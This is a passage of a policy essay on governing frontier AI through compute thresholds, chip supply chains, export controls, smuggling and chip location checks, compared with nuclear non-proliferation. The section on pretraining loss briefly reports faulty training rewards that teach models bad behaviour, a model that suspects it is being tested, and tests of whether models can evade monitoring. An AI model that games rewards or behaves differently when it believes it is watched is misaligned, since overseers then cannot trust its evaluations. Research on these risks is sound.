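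Know-how may be the most closely guarded of these resources. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. But know-how can leak in a conversation or a stolen file, which makes it a weaker barrier than a nuclear programme's centrifuges.

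### How much computation a frontier model takes

The most direct evidence on training runs comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, Kaplan also thinks that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

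In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial training on text. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion that "most" allows exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's largest model of mid-2026, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that the company's next big run may take around 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, developers still make their largest models with very large runs, but models slightly below the top no longer need them.

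Epoch AI's estimates for earlier models show the same pattern. Its Capabilities Index, in the last column, combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
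| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the operations, and matched Grok 4 using about one eighty-sixth. These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points. DeepSeek and Moonshot could also learn from what others had already done. Still, only an enormous error could erase the difference with Grok 4.

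Laws that define frontier AI by the size of a training run can cover obsolete models and miss more capable new ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which is above most of the Claude models of 2026. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would cover GPT-4, which is obsolete, and miss Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are far more capable.

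### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If it improves by a factor of g each year, the time until a run of 10^24 operations can do what now takes 10^26 is

years = log(100) / log(g)

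For g = 6 this comes to 2.6 years. The answer is sensitive to the rate, and other evidence gives different rates.

| Evidence | Gain per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Estimate cited in the MIRI draft agreement | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 |
| Industry rumours | 10 | 2.0 |

The lowest rate comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest runs used only 10^19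 operations, and they judged the models on fairly easy tests. Leading companies have private methods and much larger budgets.

The highest rate comes from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He has heard rumours of tenfold gains, but explains that such figures can mislead because some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, cuts the computation needed by a tenth in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. But he thinks the bias is small when a company compares this year's run with last year's, because last year's may be only three times smaller.

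Governments, however, would be asking about a run a hundred times smaller, where the bias could be much greater. If small runs got only half of the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, the sixfold rate would fall to about 2.4-fold. The requirement would then take 5.1 years to drop to 10^24, giving governments twice as long to adapt.

The faster the computing requirement falls, the sooner inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, as the MIRI researchers foresaw.

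### One training run or a developer's whole budget

The final training run is only part of the computing that goes into a frontier model. Researchers first try out many ideas, most of which fail. They also use chips to generate artificial training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives these reasons for still calling compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His two statements are compatible because he thinks the size of the final run has become a poor guide, while total compute remains decisive.

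One way to picture the total's effect is a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. Under this formula, a company that cut its research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of its chips, as in the slowdown Dean and Larsen describe, would still progress at 58 per cent of its former speed if its labour stayed the same. The true slowdown would probably be greater, since AI systems that do research need chips too. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after allowing for the extra chips Anthropic would have wanted to give its researchers. He concludes that this supports regulating research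 compute.

The case for limiting the size of a single run rests on the assumption that capability depends on that size, which the figures for 2026 contradict. Limiting total research compute requires only that experiments need chips, which Kaplan and Altman both confirm. In a reply to Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that if a company merely refrains from training a forbidden model, its researchers keep finding better methods, and a rival that steals those methods can end the pause at once.

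Total compute is harder to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt safety work and outside access to models, and to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They think activities that use little compute hardly matter, because the limit concerns the bulk of the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that outside evaluators check the numbers.

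A limit on total compute would slow companies that invent new methods more than those that copy them. Inventing a method takes thousands of experiments, while a group that already knows the method needs only the final training run. For this reason, backslashN calls Anthropic's figures very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such scheme, Plan A, would have made algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. That assumption fails sooner if the final run needs less compute.

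### How far the followers are behind

The delay between the best closed model and the best open-weight one shows how long a developer's lead lasts. Raschka measures it as the number of days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's earlier score. By his count, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, equal to 8 points on its index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

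Delays look longer on harder or more private tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, covers hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found delays of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The most likely reason is that developers can train on material resembling a public test, intentionally or not, so public scores make the trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are.

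The lag between open models and the most capable ones has also varied over time. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, a month earlier, with DeepSeek-V3. The studies used different tests, and one strong release can change the result. By mid-2026, the gap in the second study was between two and three and a half months.

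These comparisons leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心, by September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale in early December, scored 179.4, and an internal model from November scored 186.3. The leaders are therefore some months further ahead than public comparisons show.

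Even a ten-month delay is short for controlling AI the way governments control nuclear technology. Governments expected a country without enrichment plants to need years to build a bomb, and they could use that time for sanctions and talks. An AI developer's lead gives governments months before a model with equivalent abilities may be free to download. The delay is still useful for preparing defences, such as repairing software before hackers can exploit it.

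### Distillation, scattered sites and copied parameters

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce answers similar to the teacher's. This is much cheaper than discovering the same skills by trial and error. In January 2025 DeepSeek published small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mainly from its R1 model.

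By a rough calculation, this takes little compute. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples contain 4 billion tokens. Training a student model with 70 billion parameters on them takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, which is less than a fiftieth of what the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. This total leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher and the student's starting parameters, so a limit based on the student's own training would miss most of the compute used to create the student.

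Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because the student model mostly learns what the teacher model demonstrates. It also requires access to the teacher, which its developer can limit by hiding the model's reasoning, restricting the number of questions or closing suspicious accounts. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a developer has relied on distillation, since few companies describe their training data in full. The more followers depend on it, the more a slowdown among the leaders would slow them as well.

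Training across several sites could weaken a different part of the visibility premise. The chips in a training run normally exchange results many times a minute over very fast connections, which is why developers put them in one building. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their results, so the links between sites can be much slower.

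If the 37,000 chips in the earlier example of a secret training run were split among a hundred sites, each site would draw half a megawatt, too little for satellites to single out. But the operator would still need all the chips, and if they were on a registry, random checks would be as likely to find them as before, because the odds depend on the number of chips, not their location. Scattering the chips helps a cheat mainly if they were never registered.

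Public demonstrations of training across distant sites have so far been small. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. Training on about a trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 as many as a run of 10^26. Sites also lose some efficiency by combining their results less often, and with methods like DiLoCo each site needs enough chips to hold the whole model. A wealthy company that links a few large data centres with its own cables faces much milder problems, but those data centres remain easy to see.

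Copying a finished model avoids training altogether, and nuclear technology has no equivalent. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's parameters leaves the original untouched, so no inventory would reveal the theft. Spies copied the design of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. With AI, the parameter file serves as both the design and the material, so whoever has it needs only enough chips to run it.

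Running even a very large model takes a modest number of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen. At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Holding them in the fast memory of Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, would take about 38 chips, worth a little over a million dollars at the price the MIRI researchers used. That exceeds their limit of 16 unmonitored chips, so the limit would make such a model harder to run, though people can compress the parameters or accept slower answers. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but a small group with a harmful purpose wouldn't need to do that.

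### Measuring the model instead of the run

If operations are a poor guide to ability, governments could try to limit ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. He proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

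Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gave to "chocolate". After repeating this for every word in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results to get the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

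OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, or 47 per cent, and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent, though he does not know what they will be.

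Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's data that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than in the preceding years. At that pace OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027, so a common limit at that level would have to come quickly.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but has three reservations about using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, yet on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*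 (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the number look worse than it should. They could change the final phase of pretraining, or add other training goals, without much harm to the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by raising it. Making a model look weak on broad tests of ability is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results.

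His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards the model can teach it bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, the smallest model scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

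Average loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the same uncertainty over more predictions, so the average loss is lower even if the two models are equally good. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would be easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same problem but still finds the measure useful, mainly for tracking successive models from one company.

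Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add broad capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. These would describe a model's abilities much better than a count of operations does. But compute appealed to advocates of inspection because inspectors can estimate how many chips a site holds from its power supply and cooling, whereas only someone with access to the model can measure its loss or test its abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, which would help with companies that cooperate but not with hidden projects.

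## Will the supply of AI chips stay in a few hands?

Outside evaluators cannot test a model they do not know exists, but governments may still be able to keep chips away from a hidden project. This depends on the supply premise, that advanced AI chips depend on a few firms in a few countries. The premise is true at the end of 2026, but it has to stay true for as long as a treaty or inspectorate would need it. American export controls have been testing it since October 2022.

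Sastry and colleagues make the best-known argument for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is detectable, because a big project needs thousands of chips and the buildings, power and cooling to match. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so a few governments can influence the whole market.

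Chips are excludable only while their supply is concentrated, because otherwise a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. They also become harder to count once they leave the factory. Ansari points out that export controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it is moved on through a third country, and stop banned customers from renting it over the internet. The controls don't provide any of these abilities.

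### The chain, link by link

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. They send the design to a factory, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines from another supplier. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that the processor spends less time waiting for data.

| Link | Main suppliers | China's position |
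|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Huawei is one of the five |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan), with roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced production; Samsung and Intel | SMIC, with older 5–7 nanometre-class processes |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only commercial maker | No commercial supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), with nearly all of it | CXMT is building up production |
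| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Several domestic firms |

The five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. But design is the least secure of these bottlenecks. Nvidia has long led, but according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's chips doubled in a single quarter and reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Competition among the four American designers does little to weaken the premise that supply will stay in a few hands, because they all rely on TSMC.

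Controls would be most effective on lithography machines. A buyer who cannot get an EUV machine loses every chip it would have printed over many years, and only ASML sells these machines. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once competed with ASML, never brought one to market. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell one to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints its best chips with an older kind of machine. That machine has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

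This control works slowly, because machines already in a country's factories keep printing chips. Restricting high-bandwidth memory would work faster, since a factory without it cannot finish the processors it has already made. If the aim is to count chips rather than block their sale, the best place to do it is TSMC, because nearly all advanced chips pass through it. Finished chips are the hardest to control, because they are small and valuable and may change hands several times before anyone switches them on.

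### Four years of export controls

The United States has used its position at several of these links, but not steadily.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned to pass the first ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
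| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model parameters | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restrictions | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
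| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The January 2026 change was large. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that it could have allowed exports of up to one million chips. The H200 is a generation old, but IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented groups of AI chips still relied mainly on that generation in December 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

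From the start of the controls until the November rule, American law generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS (2026), the bureau of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores nearly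 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in about six weeks at the speeds assumed earlier. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model parameters. The US government is therefore tightening controls on chips while giving up a control on model parameters, which are easier to move than chips.

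### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest estimate of smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Its uncertainty range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this range. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total at the equivalent of 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

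Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. That would be a respectable result if the aim were to keep the United States ahead, but it is a failure for an agreement that limits individual models. The secret run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example needed 37,000 chips, so smugglers may have brought in enough for about 18 such runs at once, and even the low estimate would be enough for seven.

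Export enforcement has produced large cases, but only months or years after the shipments. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over phone networks, lists other cases, including charges in August 2025 against two people in California over shipments that had allegedly gone on since October 2022, and the arrest in October 2026 of the owner of a California server business over exports worth more than $300 million. Investigators pieced these cases together from shipping and payment records. By comparison, the IAEA tries to detect missing bomb material within weeks. A large training run takes about three months, so it could finish before investigators discovered that the chips had been diverted. Publicly alleged cases add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000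 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's middle estimate, and courts have yet to rule on most of them.

Comparing countries' trade statistics is another way to check for smuggling, much as the IAEA compares one state's declarations with another's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but does not prove it.

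Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies.

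A supplier can check on its customers' chips, but it lacks an inspector's powers. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia staff who visited its sites could account for only about 86,000. The 50,000 unaccounted for include many of a newer, faster type and together equal about 111,000 H100s, three times what the secret run needs. Huang testified that Megaspeed did not want his staff to look into all the boxes, and Nvidia then stopped supplying the company, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating. Nvidia's count worked much as nuclear accounting does, but when it came up short, Nvidia had no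 right to open the boxes and could only refuse further sales.

### Checking where a chip is

If chips could report their own location, governments would not need to reconstruct their journeys afterwards. The usual proposal is for a server at a known place to send a chip a request and time the reply. Only that chip can reply correctly, because it holds a secret key. No signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The check cannot locate a chip that has stopped responding, but the authorities would know which owner to visit first.

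No American law required such checks in early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. By 3 December congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two related measures would go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment, and SMIC's existing machines need maintenance.

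The technical disagreement over chip tracking seems smaller than the public dispute suggests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and nobody put anything in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt software that can track the chips for government audits.

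The act may turn out weaker than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose from several mechanisms, including location checks and "periodic" audits, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can move the chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits.

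BIS also has very limited staff and resources for tracing chips through many companies and countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Automatic checks would help. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, argues that they would also let the United States export more chips, since it would no longer have to choose between broad bans and large-scale smuggling. The checks would not cover chips already sold without them.

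### What China can make for itself

Chinese factories can make processors in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year.

Chinese AI chips are lower in quality than Western ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would take about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more electricity and harder engineering. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the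 next few years.

Memory is the tightest limit at present. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Meanwhile Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the difference in total output:

- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

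Huawei would therefore produce about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 per cent as much in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only 11 per cent as much. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips worldwide, Huawei's would have to grow about fourteenfold in two years to reach 1 per cent.

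Forecasts of when China will be self-sufficient in AI chips differ mostly because forecasters define self-sufficiency differently. If it means matching American quantities, no forecast here puts it within China's reach this decade. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to make up for its older manufacturing processes, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, that it had not yet made a working chip, and that the government was aiming for working chips in 2028.

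Training a frontier model takes far less computing power than the United States has. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, but at the speeds assumed earlier it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 41 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, according to Kaplan of Anthropic. Huawei's Ascend chips would probably be slower in practice because of their software, and some may contain foreign parts, since analysts who opened Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Still, a state that already has a site like this could train a model near the frontier without buying any more American chips.

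The inefficiency of these chips helps inspectors. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, not counting cooling, compared with 1.4 kilowatts including cooling in the earlier example. A hidden data centre built on Chinese chips would be larger and hotter than one with the same computing power built on Nvidia's, and so easier to notice by satellite.

### Do controls speed up substitution or buy time?

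Critics of the controls, such as Horowitz and Kahn, expect them to push China into making substitutes, and a ban on sales also gives Huawei a protected market. Some evidence supports this. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that those chips were used for some of the training, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* recounts. Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips, and the early stage is usually the most demanding. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to be used to train them.

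Defenders answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022, and it did set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. The controls mainly changed how quickly it could build one. CFR argues that Chinese demand for AI computing is growing so fast that the shortage will get worse, and that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it multiplied its production a hundredfold. If Huawei sells everything it can make, American exports would add to China's supply without taking customers from Huawei, at least for now.

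The two claims apply to different parts of the supply chain. Controls on finished chips probably encourage substitution, since they raise the price Chinese customers will pay for domestic ones. Controls on EUV machines and memory slow it, because they deny Huawei what it needs to meet that demand. A government whose main goal was delay would therefore control the equipment most tightly, but much of American policy since 2022 has targeted the chips.

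The time gained has also been worth less than the hardware figures suggest, because the controls have produced a large lead in chips but only a small one in models. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed model in December 2026. The controls could still give governments time to build an inspection system, but the location checks that Congress began to consider in May 2025 are not yet law.

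### Nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated today than nuclear supply has been since its first years. More than a dozen countries mine uranium. Four companies do nearly all commercial enrichment: one each from Russia, France and China, and a British, Dutch and German partnership. But a state that wants a bomb doesn't need to buy from them if it can build its own centrifuges.

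Pakistan showed how nuclear technology can spread beyond its original suppliers. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that did research for a British, Dutch and German enrichment partnership. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its weapons. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts made in a Malaysian factory. The network collapsed after American and allied authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had been operating for more than 25 years.

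Chipmaking technology would be harder to spread than the centrifuge technology that A. Q. Khan sold. Centrifuges are difficult to make, but a country with modest industry could build thousands of them from stolen drawings and imported parts. An EUV machine depends on mirrors, lasers and other components that a few specialised firms spent decades learning to make, and a chip factory needs many other tools that are about as difficult to produce. For this reason, Belfield's count, which found far fewer suppliers for chips than for nuclear equipment, probably understates the difference.

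But the most important leak may be the smuggling of the chips themselves. Pakistan still needed years to produce any bomb material after it got a stolen centrifuge design, while a smuggled chip is useful as soon as it arrives.

The early concentration of uranium supply was also a poor guide to what followed. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's known supplies of high-grade uranium ore, and some American officials expected this to delay a Soviet bomb for many years. The Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe and tested a weapon in 1949. A determined state can often make do with an inferior input if it is willing to pay for enough of it, and Huawei is taking a similar approach by using more chips to compensate for weaker ones.

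The nuclear exporters did have a common purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The chip controls have no such shared purpose, since their main target, China, is one of the two leading AI powers. China has a strong incentive to get around the controls, and selling restricted American chips is not illegal there. Washington also can't count on China to want the chips it does offer. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. This complicates plans such as Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement, which offer access to chips as the reward for joining.

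Controls aimed at China get weaker as Huawei makes more chips. This would not weaken controls that China helped to run, because the world would then have two groups of suppliers, as it did for nuclear technology during the Cold War, and a third country would still have almost nowhere else to buy.

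## Has shared fear of catastrophe produced agreement between great powers?

China and the United States would each help run chip controls only if they themselves wanted restraint. The fear premise is that both will want it because their leaders share a fear of AI catastrophe. We can test this against nuclear history. Leaders in Washington and Moscow feared nuclear war from the late 1940s, but they did not agree to limit weapons testing until 1963 or the number of their missiles until 1972.

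### The Baruch Plan

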